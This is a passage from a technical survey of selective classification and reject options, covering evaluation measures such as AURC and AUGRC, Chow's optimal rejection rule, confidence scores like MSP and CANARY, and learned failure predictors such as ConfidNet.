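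*UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) treats some errors as worse than others. It gives each of 15,000 questions its own penalty for failure, based on language models' judgements of which of four failures would have the gravest and the mildest consequences. Its measure, UtilityAUC, averages the resulting benefit or harm over all levels of coverage. Two systems with the same error rate and the same ranking of errors can get different scores if one makes more harmful mistakes. The general form of AUGRC also allows errors of different sizes, so the new contribution is the set of penalties. Their quality depends on the language models' judgements, although Lei and colleagues checked a selection against human ratings.

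### The threshold in use

Each measure suits a different decision.

| Question | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Which score ranks this classifier's errors best? | Failure AUROC |
| Which combination of classifier and score lets fewer errors through, if the threshold is still open? | AUGRC, or AURC if confident errors matter most |
| How much extra work does it take to catch a required share of errors? | False-rejection rate at that detection probability |
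| What does the deployed rule do? | Coverage, selective risk, silent-failure rate, detection probability and false-rejection rate at its threshold |

An average over all thresholds is of little help in judging a rejection rule at the coverage an operator will use. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) as the expected selective risk when the target coverage is picked uniformly at random, which no operator does. For example, a clinic that can review at most 20% of its scans will never use coverage levels below 80%, but those levels make up four-fifths of the average.

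Scores A and B in the table of ten outputs have the same AUGRC, and B has a much better AURC. At 80% coverage, one of A's eight accepted outputs is wrong, compared with three of B's. At 40% coverage, one of A's four accepted outputs is wrong and none of B's are. The better score therefore depends on the intended coverage and can't be chosen from either average alone.

The average and the error rate at a fixed coverage can also rank rules differently on real data. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) reports one such experiment and explains that a rule can get a good average by doing best at 50% to 70% coverage, yet do worse than its rivals at 80%. Jiang and colleagues compared two scores for a program that matches disease names in medical texts to a database. One score had the better AUGRC (0.102 against 0.113), but at 10% coverage the other's accepted matches were 8.2 percentage points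 more accurate. That gap could be due to chance.

Traub and colleagues recommend AUGRC for developing and benchmarking methods, and measures at a fixed threshold for specific applications. If an application rules out some range of coverage, they suggest averaging over the rest. Many evaluations now report both kinds of measure. *ShiftGuard* (2026), for example, reports selective risk at 50%, 70%, 80% and 90% coverage, along with AURC and failure AUROC. Each figure is estimated from a limited number of test errors, so it needs its own confidence bound.

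A result at the right coverage can still mislead if the evaluator sets the threshold on the test data, because an operator has to set it before seeing the data it will be used on. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) uses target calibration error, the average size of the gap between the selective risk a threshold was meant to achieve and the risk it achieves on test data. This metric does not distinguish rules that are safer than intended from rules that are riskier, so an operator would also want to know the direction of the gap.

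Herzog and colleagues simulated the operator's position more fully by setting a threshold each month from the previous six months' scores, aiming to send 400 apps to analysts, and applying it to the new apps. They measured the effect with F1, which combines the share of malware warnings that are correct with the share of malware that the detector finds. For most of the detectors, F1 was lower on the accepted apps than on all apps without rejection, because the rule withheld a larger share of the correct malware warnings than of the errors. They also measured the share of each month's errors that fell among its 400 least confident outputs, which is the detection probability for a fixed amount of review. The detectors that did well on this measure often did not have the highest F1 on accepted apps.

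## The best possible rejection rule and the errors it misses

The measures so far compare one confidence score with another, but they don't show how good a score could be. Chow found the best possible rejection rule for a designer who knows the true probability of every class for every input. No real designer knows these probabilities, and even the ideal rule lets errors through.

### Chow's rule

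Let an error cost 1, a correct output cost nothing and a rejection cost d. For a given input, let p be the true probability of the most likely class. If the system accepts that class as the label, it will be wrong with probability 1 − p, so accepting costs 1 − p on average. Rejecting costs d. Rejection is therefore cheaper when 1 − p is greater than d, or equivalently when

p < 1 − d

The decision on one input doesn't affect the loss on any other, so choosing the option with the lower loss on each input also gives the lowest total loss.

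With d = 0.2, the rule rejects an input if p, the probability of its top class, is below 0.8. At p = 0.7, accepting has an expected loss of 0.3, so rejecting reduces the expected loss by 0.1. At p = 0.9, accepting has an expected loss of only 0.1, so the system should accept. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule doesn't require the exact probability, only whether it is above the threshold. Here, the system accepts the input whether p is 0.88 or 0.96.

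The table applies this to 10,000 inputs in an invented two-class task, with a classifier that always picks the likelier class.

| Kind of input | True probability of the label | Inputs | Expected errors | Correct outputs rejected per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.99 | 6,000 | 60 | 99 |
| Fairly clear | 0.9 | 2,000 | 200 | 9 |
| Doubtful | 0.7 | 1,000 | 300 | 2.3 |
| Toss-up | 0.5 | 1,000 | 500 | 1 |

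Accepting everything gives a total loss of 1,060. With d = 0.2, Chow's rule rejects the doubtful inputs and the toss-ups, which leaves 260 errors and 2,000 rejections, for a total loss of 660. Rejecting only the toss-ups would give a loss of 760, and rejecting the fairly clear inputs as well as the doubtful ones and the toss-ups would give 860.

### One ranking for every version of the problem

A designer who can't say how bad a rejection is compared with an error may cap selective risk or fix coverage instead. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* proves that both approaches lead to the same strategy as Chow's. If a rule accepts a doubtful input and rejects a clearer one, swapping the two lowers the risk without changing coverage, so the original rule wasn't optimal. The best rule therefore accepts inputs in descending order of p, and the three approaches differ only in where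 they stop.

Sometimes the stopping point falls inside a group of equally risky inputs. If the cap on selective risk is 5%, the system can accept all the clear and fairly clear inputs and 560 of the doubtful ones, which it can choose at random. The result also holds for a classifier that doesn't always pick the most likely class. In that case, p is the true probability that its label is right.

Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, reach this ranking by treating rejection as a statistical test of whether the output is wrong. They compare how common an input is among the classifier's correct outputs with how common it is among its errors. If the classifier's accuracy is a, Bayes' rule connects this ratio to p:

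p / (1 − p) = a / (1 − a) × (density among correct outputs) / (density among errors)

The factor a / (1 − a) is the same for every input, so ranking inputs by the ratio gives the same order as ranking them by p. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a statistical result from 1933, implies that rejecting the inputs with the lowest ratio misses the fewest errors of any rule that uses the same inputs and has the same false-rejection rate.

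A designer who knew the true probabilities could work out how many errors get through without labelled data. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* shows that the error rate follows from how the rejection rate changes with the threshold. In the example, relaxing the threshold first admits 60% of inputs, each with a 1% chance of error, then another 20%, each with a 10% chance. So the silent-failure rate is 0.6% + 2%, or 2.6%, which matches the 260 errors.

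Real systems have to estimate the probabilities, so a single threshold may not be optimal. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) proposes a separate threshold for each class. This can help if, for example, a network is more overconfident about one class than another, so that the same score corresponds to a different chance of error in each.

### The oracle and the optimal rule

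An oracle rule would reject all 1,060 errors and nothing else, giving 89.4% coverage and zero selective risk. At the same coverage, the optimal rule rejects the 1,000 toss-ups and 60 doubtful inputs, catching about 518 errors, slightly less than half. With d = 0.2, the optimal rule catches 800 errors, or 75%, but also withholds 1,200 correct outputs.

Catching each remaining error requires rejecting many more correct outputs. Where the true probability of being correct is 0.9, catching 10 errors means rejecting about 90 correct outputs, because nothing in the inputs separates them. In general, where that probability is p, catching one error means rejecting p / (1 − p) correct outputs on average. Chow's rule with d = 0.2 stops at four correct outputs per error, because it counts each rejection as 0.2 of an error, and five rejections are then as bad as the one error they prevent.

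A better confidence score can't overcome this limit, but better inputs can, because the "true probability" always depends on the information the system is given. A blurred scan may leave a 10% chance that a tumour is malignant, while a sharper scan of the same patient might show whether it is.

### If a detector can spot an error, why not correct it?

In a two-class task, anyone who knows that an output is wrong also knows the right answer. Even an uncertain detector can therefore improve the classifier, because if more than half of the outputs it flags are wrong, flipping all of them raises accuracy. Once a designer has made every such improvement, each output is at least as likely to be right as wrong, so at most half of the outputs that the reject option withholds will be errors.

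Rejection can still be useful. If a label has a 60% chance of being right, flipping it would make an error more likely, but a 40% risk of error may still be too high to accept. The argument does show that if a two-class classifier is already well corrected, no reject option can catch many of its errors while withholding few correct outputs.

In *CheXbreak*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2021) tried flipping on chest X-rays. They took ten leading models from a public competition, each of which gave yes-or-no answers for five findings, and trained separate detectors to predict when each answer was wrong. The detectors used the model's output and clinical details that the model had not been given, such as the patient's age and sex. The best detectors had an average failure AUROC of 0.88, with 0.96 for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) and 0.92 for oedema. Yet flipping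 the answers rated most likely to be wrong raised F1 by only 0.008 for consolidation and 0.003 for oedema.

A good error detector can easily create more errors than it removes when used to correct outputs. If 5% of outputs are wrong, a detector that catches 90% of errors and flags 10% of correct outputs will flag 4.5 errors and 9.5 correct outputs in every 100. Flipping all the flagged outputs would create more than twice as many errors as it removed.

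The argument also assumes that both kinds of error do equal harm. Chen and colleagues set each model's cut-off to balance the shares of sick and healthy patients it identified correctly, not to maximise accuracy. For a rare finding, such a cut-off can produce positive answers that are more likely to be wrong than right. A hospital might want to keep those answers, because a missed disease can do more harm than a false alarm.

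With many classes, detecting an error can be much easier than correcting it. Suppose a network gives one dog breed a probability of 0.3 and each of 19 others less than 0.1. If these probabilities are accurate, its label is wrong 70% of the time, and any other label would be wrong more than 90% of the time. A reject option can therefore withhold mostly errors, even though changing the labels would make them less accurate.

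Extra information can also reveal an error without revealing the answer. Many account numbers include a check digit, which a computer calculates from the other digits. If a machine misreads one digit, the check digit usually won't match the calculated value, but the mismatch doesn't show which digit is wrong. In a two-class task, by contrast, any extra evidence that a prediction is probably wrong is also evidence for the other class.

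*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021) proves that a detector that withstands deliberate image alterations up to a certain size can be turned into a classifier that withstands alterations half as large, though the classifier may be impractically slow. The proof doesn't cover ordinary errors.

A detector may also show that a model's confidence needs correcting even when its labels don't. Gollakota, Gopalan and Karan (2025), in *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, prove that a separate predictor can estimate a model's losses better than the model's own probabilities do if and only if the model is miscalibrated on some identifiable subgroup of inputs. For example, a model might report 90% confidence on all scans but be right on only 60% of those from one machine. If a detector discovers this, the designer can lower the model's confidence on those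 scans to 60%. The labels stay the same, since 60% is still more than half, but the ranking of scans by confidence improves.

### Why real systems fall short of the oracle

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measure how far a system's accuracy on accepted outputs falls below the oracle's at the same coverage. For a classifier with accuracy a, the oracle is perfect up to coverage a, and beyond that its accuracy is a divided by the coverage. Averaged over all coverage levels, the gap equals e-AURC. They attribute it to five sources:

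- Some inputs are ambiguous, so even the best possible label is sometimes wrong.
- The classifier is too limited to find the best label.
- The confidence score ranks inputs in the wrong order.
- The test set is finite, which adds a chance error that halves when the set becomes four times as large.
- Training was imperfect, or conditions have changed since.

The paper gives formulas for the first three and states that the gap is never larger than the sum. But the formula for the classifier's limitations is wrong. In the two-class case, let η be the true probability of class 1 and q the true probability that the classifier's label is right. Then q is η when the classifier predicts class 1 and 1 − η when it predicts class 0. The paper averages |q − η| over accepted inputs, but |q − η| is zero for every prediction of class 1 and |1 − 2η| for every prediction of class 0. When η is 0.1, class 0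 is the best possible prediction, yet |q − η| is 0.8, and it would be zero if the two classes swapped names.

The stated bound can therefore fail. Suppose η is 0.3 for every input and the classifier always predicts class 1. It is right 30% of the time, so at 30% coverage the oracle's accuracy is 100% and the system's is 30%, a gap of 0.7. The ambiguity term is 0.3 and the other two are zero. The bound holds when the classifier predicts class 1 only where class 1 is at least as likely as class 0, though it may be much larger than the actual gap.

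Replacing |q − η| with max(η, 1 − η) − q, the extra chance of error compared with the best label, repairs the bound. In the example this term is 0.4, and the sum is exactly 0.7. But the repaired terms for ambiguity and the classifier's limitations always add up to the selective risk. The gap can't exceed the selective risk, because the oracle can't be more than 100% accurate, so the ranking term only makes the bound looser. The five sources are a reasonable list of causes, but the terms don't measure how much of the gap each source causes.

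The gap between the oracle and an actual rejection rule is exactly the sum of two distances, one from the oracle to the optimal rule for the same classifier and one from that optimal rule to the actual rule. Rabanser and Papernot's longer proof uses this split as an intermediate step. In the example of 10,000 inputs, the optimal rule is 96.75% accurate at 80% coverage, 3.25 points below the oracle. If a real score reached 95%, bad ranking would account for the other 1.75 points of the 5-point gap, and a better score could recover only those.

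### Experiments on the gap

To study ambiguity, Rabanser and Papernot generated points in two interlocking crescents, one for each class, and added noise until the crescents overlapped. Accuracy at a given coverage fell as the noise grew. It was also lower on the CIFAR photographs that human annotators disagreed about most. To study the classifier's limitations, they compared simple models with more powerful ones, which came closer to the oracle.

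On multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, the larger of two Gemma 3 language models had a smaller gap than the other (0.082 against 0.107), but it also answered more questions correctly (74.5% against 59.6%). At those error rates, a random ranking would give gaps of about 0.219 and 0.308. The larger model's gap is 37% of its random value and the smaller model's is 35%, so the improvement seems to come from fewer errors rather than better ranking.

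Another experiment with the smaller model found a gap of 0.018 on the easiest quarter of the questions and 0.316 on the "noisiest" quarter. The paper attributes the difference to ambiguity, but it sorted the questions by how much people and language models agreed on them, and they can also disagree on a hard exam question that has a clear answer.

The gap also widened when conditions changed, rising on CIFAR-10 from 0.004 for clean images to 0.106 for the most heavily corrupted ones. Some of that increase must come from the larger number of errors.

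The clearest experiment concerns calibration by temperature scaling, which divides all of a network's raw scores by the same number before softmax. Designers choose the number to make confidence match accuracy. Scaling never changes the predicted label, so any change in the gap comes from the ranking. Rabanser gives the results for two networks on CIFAR-100. Calibration error is the average difference between confidence and accuracy across groups of outputs with similar confidence.

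| Method | Small network: calibration error | Small network: gap | ResNet-18: calibration error | ResNet-18: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.142 | 0.086 | 0.052 | 0.033 |
| MSP with temperature scaling | 0.008 | 0.085 | 0.045 | 0.033 |
| Self-adaptive training | 0.116 | 0.081 | 0.034 | 0.028 |
| Average of five networks | 0.019 | 0.065 | 0.026 | 0.026 |

Temperature scaling removed almost all of the small network's calibration error but left its gap practically unchanged. Self-adaptive training, which gradually replaces doubtful training labels with the network's own predictions, reduced the gap a little. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced it most. The last two methods can change the predicted labels as well as the ranking, so some of their advantage may come from higher accuracy.

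Temperature scaling can change how inputs rank by confidence only when there are three or more classes. With two, confidence depends only on the difference between the raw scores, so the order stays the same. Rabanser and Papernot compare an input with raw scores −2, −3 and −3 to one with 0, −0.1 and −3. The inputs' top probabilities are 57.6% and 51.2%. Dividing the scores by 3 changes these to 41.1% and 42.8%, so the second input then ranks higher. Rabanser and Papernot argue that such swaps require finely tuned scores, but two inputs swap whenever their order reverses once between the old temperature and the new one, which needn't be rare. The measured gaps are better evidence that the swaps make little difference.

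Rabanser and Papernot also trained a small network to predict a ResNet-18's errors from its internal features. On CIFAR-10, further training gave this predictor almost no additional advantage over the ResNet's own confidence. On CIFAR-100 and a set of car photographs, it gained a clear advantage over MSP, with or without temperature scaling, but little over the average of five networks. They conclude that a system is close to the oracle if no predictor can beat its own confidence, but this shows at most that the system is close to the optimal rule. In the example of 10,000 inputs, no predictor could improve on the true probabilities, but the optimal rule misses about half of the errors at the coverage where the oracle catches them all.

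## Confidence scores taken from the model itself

Chow's rule ranks inputs by the true probability that the label is right. A developer doesn't know that probability, but can instead use the numbers that a trained network computes when it predicts a label. Most of the common confidence scores are calculated from these numbers, without changing the network.

### Scores from the class probabilities

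MSP keeps only the largest softmax probability. The margin subtracts the second-largest probability from the largest, so it is small when two classes compete. Entropy uses all the probabilities:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

The entropy of the predicted class probabilities is zero when one class has all the probability, and highest when all classes are equally likely. High entropy means low confidence, so a reject option uses negative entropy as the confidence score.

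Suppose a classifier gives three classes probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. The MSP is 0.60 and the margin is 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30. The entropy is 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90, and the maximum for three classes is 1.10. The table compares this output with two others.

| Probabilities | MSP | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| 0.58, 0.41, 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.73 |
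| 0.55, 0.23, 0.22 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 1.00 |

MSP ranks the first output as the most trustworthy, entropy the second and the margin the third. If the probabilities are accurate, MSP is the chance that the label is right, so no other score can do better. With only two classes, all three scores give the same order. Even with ten classes, the choice of score may hardly matter. In *ShiftGuard*, the rank correlation between MSP and entropy on CIFAR-10 rounded to 1.000.

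*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) made MSP the standard baseline for deep networks. Engineers had rejected outputs with a low top score long before, as in the 1992 digit reader, but Hendrycks and Gimpel tested the idea on images, text and speech with a common measure. MSP's failure AUROC was 0.97 on handwritten digits, 0.93 on CIFAR-10, 0.87 on CIFAR-100 and 0.82 on film reviews.

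The probabilities themselves were misleading. Wrong outputs had an average MSP of 86% on the digits and 80% on CIFAR-10, and the digit classifier gave images of random noise an average MSP of 91%. Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute this to the exponential in softmax, which turns small differences between raw scores into large differences between probabilities. They concluded that MSP is a poor measure of confidence but a useful way to rank outputs.

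### Scores from the raw outputs

The maximum logit is the largest raw score before softmax. Softmax depends only on the differences between raw scores, so adding 10 to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged but raises the maximum logit by 10. The maximum logit can therefore vary between inputs for reasons unrelated to whether the predicted label is right. The energy score, which is the logarithm of the softmax denominator, has the same weakness. The logit margin, which is the gap between the two largest raw scores, is unaffected by such shifts.

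Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, compared these scores on unaltered test images. They took four networks trained on ImageNet and gave each a new final layer for each of four image collections.

| Score | Failure AUROC | AURC |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.876 | 0.055 |
| Logit margin | 0.874 | 0.056 |
| Negative entropy | 0.870 | 0.056 |
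| Maximum logit | 0.804 | 0.068 |
| Energy | 0.784 | 0.071 |

### Scores from repeated runs

A designer can also run the same input through several networks, or through one network several times with dropout, and average the class probabilities. MSP or entropy can then be computed from the average as before. A separate score measures how much the runs disagree by subtracting the average entropy of the individual runs from the entropy of the average.

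Suppose a model is run twice on a two-class input and gives the first class a probability of 0.9 in one run and 0.1 in the other. The average is 0.5, with an entropy of 0.69, while each run alone has an entropy of 0.33, so the disagreement is about 0.37. If both runs had given 0.5, the label would be just as doubtful but the disagreement would be zero, and a rule that used only disagreement would accept it. For ordinary errors, the confidence of the averaged output is therefore a safer score than disagreement.

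Averaging five separately trained networks gave the smallest gap in Rabanser and Papernot's experiments. Kalita and Singh tried a version that takes less compute, training five final layers on top of one fixed network, but AUROC rose only from 0.851 to 0.854, probably because the five layers shared the same features.

They mainly studied a score computed by altering the image instead of the network. It applies six slight changes, such as a rotation of two degrees, and combines how often the label stays the same with how much the confidence changes. This score's AUROC was 0.057 below MSP's, and it took 8 to 15 times as long to compute. A label can change only if the alteration shifts the raw scores enough to overcome the logit margin, which is already available from the original output. Among images with similar margins, the size of this shift separated errors from correct outputs hardly better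 than chance (AUROC 0.515).

Averaging the probabilities over flipped and slightly shifted copies of the image worked better. On 14 networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, it raised AUROC from 0.920 to 0.939. On 13 networks with retrained final layers, it only equalled MSP, at 0.865. It is a promising baseline, but it does not reliably improve on MSP.

### Calibration and ranking

Choosing the score with the best probability calibration can be a mistake. In one example, three scores assign different confidences to the same four outputs, of which the first three are correct and the fourth is an error.

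| | Score A | Score B | Score C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 (correct) | 75% | 74% | 99% |
| Output 2 (correct) | 75% | 74% | 98% |
| Output 3 (correct) | 75% | 75% | 97% |
| Output 4 (wrong) | 75% | 77% | 96% |
| Average confidence | 75% | 75% | 97.5% |
| Failure AUROC | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

Score A gives all four outputs a confidence of 75%, and three are correct, so it is perfectly calibrated. But no threshold can separate the error from the correct outputs, because their confidences are identical. Score B gives the error the highest confidence, which is the worst possible ranking. Its calibration error is still zero if the four outputs, whose confidences are similar, are grouped together. Score C is badly overconfident, but a threshold of 96.5% rejects only the error.

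### Repairing a broken ranking

The confidence scores of some of the most accurate ImageNet classifiers are surprisingly bad at separating errors from correct predictions. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (Cattelan and Silva, 2023) gives the example of EfficientNet-V2-XL, whose selective risk with MSP as the score never fell below 5%, however many outputs the rule rejected.

Their repair uses only the raw scores. It subtracts their mean, divides the results by a measure of their overall size and takes the largest:

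score = maxᵢ (zᵢ − z̄) / (Σⱼ |zⱼ − z̄|ᵖ)^(1/p)

Here z̄ is the mean raw score, and p controls how much the largest values dominate the measure of size. With p = 2, the clear digit from the first section (raw scores 5, 2 and 1) gets 0.79, and the scrawl (2.5, 2 and 1) gets 0.62. Doubling all of the scrawl's raw scores would raise its MSP from 55% to about 70% but leave its normalized score at 0.62. The designer chooses p using labelled images held out from training, and fewer than 500 were enough for ImageNet.

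To compare classifiers with different error rates, Cattelan and Silva divide e-AURC by its expected value for a random ranking. A perfect ranking then scores 0, and a random ranking scores 1 on average.

| Score | EfficientNet-V2-XL | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.440 | 0.184 |
| MSP, temperature tuned for calibration | 0.351 | 0.185 |
| MSP, temperature tuned for ranking | 0.196 | 0.184 |
| Logit margin | 0.194 | 0.205 |
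| Maximum logit | 0.768 | 0.338 |
| Normalized maximum logit | 0.169 | 0.202 |

Normalization cut EfficientNet-V2-XL's figure by 62%, and the network could then accept 55% of images at a selective risk of 2%. On VGG16, an older and less accurate network, no method helped noticeably, and normalization made the ranking worse. Cattelan and Silva therefore fall back on MSP unless the held-out images show a gain. Of the 84 ImageNet classifiers they tested, 58 improved noticeably.

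Temperature scaling left the ranking almost unchanged in Rabanser and Papernot's tests on CIFAR-100. In the table, however, it removed more than half of the excess on EfficientNet-V2-XL when tuned for ranking, and much less when tuned for calibration.

The networks that needed repair tended to be underconfident, so overconfidence, the usual explanation, was not the cause. One form of underconfidence is giving too much probability to very unlikely classes. Normalization with a large p, the logit margin and a low temperature all reduce the influence of those classes, which may explain why they helped the same networks.

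Cattelan and Silva suspect training methods that soften the labels. In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) explain how one such method, label smoothing, makes confidence scores worse at separating right predictions from wrong ones. It trains the network to give the right class slightly less than 100% and spread the rest over the other classes. This often makes the network more accurate, but it lowers the largest raw score more when the prediction is likely to be right than when it is likely to be wrong, so errors move up the confidence ranking.

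The repair also worked on corrupted images. Moderate corruption lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 80.8% to 58.9%. To bring accuracy on accepted images back to 80.8%, the classifier could accept at most 52.3% of the corrupted images using MSP and 58.6% using the normalized score.

### Distance in feature space

Before its final layer, a network turns the image into a list of numbers called features. A distance score measures how far these are from the features of training images. The simplest version averages the features of each class's correctly classified examples, then measures the distance from the new image to the average for its predicted class. The Mahalanobis distance also accounts for how widely the features vary and which ones vary together. A nearest-neighbour distance instead compares the image with individual training examples. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy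 deep learning* (2026), a survey, presents the Mahalanobis distance as a way to detect OOD inputs. In FD-Shifts, the Mahalanobis distance was worse than MSP at ranking ordinary errors.

It could still be useful alongside MSP. *ShiftGuard* tested this on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, combining MSP with the simple distance to the class average through logistic regression, a statistical model that turns several inputs into one probability. The classifier made 708 errors on 10,000 images.

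| Score | Failure AUROC | Errors among the 5,000 most trusted outputs | Errors among the 9,000 most trusted outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.923 | 8 | 283 |
| Distance | 0.822 | 48 | 461 |
| MSP and entropy | 0.924 | 8 | 282 |
| MSP, entropy and distance | 0.881 | 34 | 286 |

Adding distance made the ranking clearly worse, mostly among the outputs with the highest confidence scores, but it slightly reduced the calibration error, from 0.026 to 0.019. This may be because logistic regression optimizes for accurate probabilities rather than a good ranking. Most confident outputs have nearly the same MSP, so even a small contribution from distance can change their order. The experiment used one network, one training run and a crude distance measure, so it doesn't rule out better combinations.

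*Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues, 2025) uses many layers instead of one. For each layer, the method compresses the numbers passing through it, finds which clusters of training images the result resembles, and estimates class probabilities from how often images in those clusters belonged to each class. The score measures how closely the probabilities across layers match the typical pattern for the predicted class, which comes from training images that the network classified correctly and confidently.

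On ordinary CIFAR-100 errors, this score's AUROC was below MSP's for both networks tested (0.83 against 0.87, and 0.87 against 0.90). At thresholds that accepted 95% of correct outputs, it did slightly better than MSP, accepting 63% of errors instead of 65% for one network and 55% instead of 57% for the other. Its main advantage was on images altered to fool the network. For one such attack, its AUROC was 0.87, while MSP's was 0.55, little better than chance.

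### CANARY

Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, tried to isolate the information in the features that MSP lacks. They start by noting that MSP reduces the 768 features of the vision transformer ViT-B/16 to one number. From any point in feature space, MSP rises fastest in a single direction. A small step in any of the 767 independent directions at right angles to it leaves MSP unchanged to first order.

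The argument is correct, but it applies to any smooth single-number score, however good. As Shin and Kim acknowledge, it therefore shows only that there is room for additional information. They looked for useful information by experiment, varying the feature directions used to measure distance, the distance measure, and whether they compared an image with its predicted class or with all the training images.

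When distance was the only score, comparing the image with its predicted class mattered most, raising AUROC by 0.056. When they combined the distance with MSP, that gain shrank to about 0.002. They attribute this to training, which separates the classes along the directions the final layer uses. An image well inside its predicted class and far from the other classes has both a small distance and a high MSP, so the distance mostly repeats the information in MSP.

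Their own score, CANARY, tries to remove this shared part:

1. Principal component analysis finds the 512 directions in which the features of correctly classified training images vary most.
2. CANARY removes these directions from every image's features. For ViT-B/16, this leaves a residual of 256 dimensions.
3. For a new image, it measures the distance from the residual to the 100th-nearest residual among training images of the predicted class.
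4. It converts this distance and MSP into percentiles among correctly classified validation images, so that a value near 0 is unusually bad for a correct output.
5. It combines the two percentiles as w ln(MSP percentile) + (1 − w) ln(residual percentile), with w chosen on unaltered validation images.

Suppose two images both have an MSP percentile of 0.40, but their residual percentiles are 0.50 and 0.02. With w = 0.8, their scores are −0.87 and −1.52, so the system would reject the second image first.

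Combining the distance with MSP seems to deal with the overlap between them by itself, although Shin and Kim describe removing the main directions as the only way to avoid repeating MSP. Across the five main networks, the combined AUROC changed by at most 0.0021 as they varied the number of removed directions from none to 90% of the total.

The main test used five ImageNet networks and 77 shifted image sets for each. Applying 15 kinds of corruption at five intensities produced 75 of the sets. The other two were ImageNet-A, which contains natural photographs that are hard for networks to classify, and ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions. CANARY matched or improved on MSP in 382 of the 385 cases by e-AURC and in 379 by AUROC, and its largest AUROC loss was 0.0002. Its closest rival, which combines MSP with the overall length of a residual, matched or improved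 on MSP in 289. The 385 cases are not independent, because 375 of them use altered versions of the same photographs.

The improvements were consistent but mostly small. The table gives them as increases in AUROC over MSP.

| Network | MSP's AUROC on unaltered images | Weight on MSP (w) | Average gain under shift | Gain on ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.878 | 0.95 | 0.0008 | 0.0017 |
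| ResNet-50 | 0.876 | 0.95 | 0.0012 | 0.0062 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.871 | 0.80 | 0.0045 | 0.0146 |
| Swin-B | 0.861 | 0.80 | 0.0079 | 0.0191 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.848 | 0.70 | 0.0088 | 0.0280 |

CANARY helped more under shift when MSP was worse at ranking errors on unaltered images. This held for two versions of ViT-B/16 that differed only in their final stage of training. The one with the weaker MSP gained 0.0042 on average, and the other gained 0.0008.

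The count of 382 covers only shifted images. The evidence for unaltered images is less direct and suggests smaller gains. Shin and Kim tuned the weights on unaltered images, and the resulting score relies heavily on MSP. On another network, DINOv2, the gain grew steadily as the corruption became stronger. CANARY will therefore probably add little for a developer whose inputs resemble the training data if MSP already works well.

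CANARY's advantage over simpler fixes is also uncertain, because the comparison included 19 other scores but not logit normalization. CANARY helped most on networks where MSP ranks errors poorly, and normalization may fix some of those networks more simply.

### Errors that look like correct outputs

CANARY cannot detect an error if the image's features are typical of the wrong class. Ordinary training can produce such errors, and the other scores miss them too.

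One cause of confident errors is a spurious cue, a pattern that occurs with a class in the training data but doesn't define it. If nearly every wolf in the training photographs stands in snow and nearly every husky stands on grass, the network may learn to classify them by background. A husky in snow then gets a high probability for wolf, a large margin, and features close to those of real wolves. Five networks trained on the same photographs may well learn the same cue, so their agreement doesn't show that the prediction is correct.

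A network can also learn how common each class was in its training data. Kalita and Singh trained classifiers on retinal scans in which 47% of the eyes were healthy, then tested them on scans with equal numbers from each of four classes. The four convolutional networks labelled 62% to 65% of the scans correctly, yet their labels stayed the same under more than 91% of the slight changes made to the images. Correcting for the class frequencies closed about 40% of the gap between accuracy and consistency.

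Overfitting, in which a network fits the details of its training examples too closely, raises confidence overall. The classifier in *ShiftGuard* had an average MSP of 98.1% on 1,000 images not used in its training, but only 92.4% of its labels were correct. This overconfidence does not necessarily worsen the ranking, and the most confident networks in Cattelan and Silva's study tended to rank errors better. But some errors receive very high confidence, and the scores are less effective at detecting those. When Kalita and Singh looked only at outputs with an MSP of at least 90%, each run had about 600, of which 15 were wrong. Among these outputs, the logit margin had an AUROC of 0.773, and checking whether the label stayed the same after slight changes to the image was no better than chance at detecting errors.

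Wrong training labels can have a similar effect. A large network can memorise isolated mistakes and repeat them on similar images. Systematic mistakes are harder to find. If annotators regularly labelled one species of bird as another, the network will learn to do the same with high confidence. If the same annotators labelled the test set, those outputs will count as correct in the evaluation.

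## Models trained to predict another model's errors

A failure predictor is a model trained to predict whether another model's output is wrong. It can learn what a particular network's errors look like, unlike most of the scores in the previous section, which come from fixed formulas. Some developers add a failure predictor to a finished classifier, while others train the classifier and its rejection rule together.

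### ConfidNet

Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, built ConfidNet, a small network that helps detect a trained image classifier's errors. They trained it to predict the true-class probability, which is the softmax probability the classifier gives to the correct class, rather than a right-or-wrong label. The true-class probability equals the maximum softmax probability (MSP) when the classifier is right and is lower, often much lower, when it is wrong. For example, if a classifier gives a photograph of a husky 90% for wolf and 8% for husky, MSP is 0.90 and the true-class probability is 0.08.

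A true-class probability above 1/2 guarantees that the output is right, because no other class can have a higher probability. With K classes, a value below 1/K guarantees that the output is wrong, because some other class must have more than 1/K. Between 1/K and 1/2, the output may be right or wrong. The table shows this for a digit reader with three classes when the true digit is 8.

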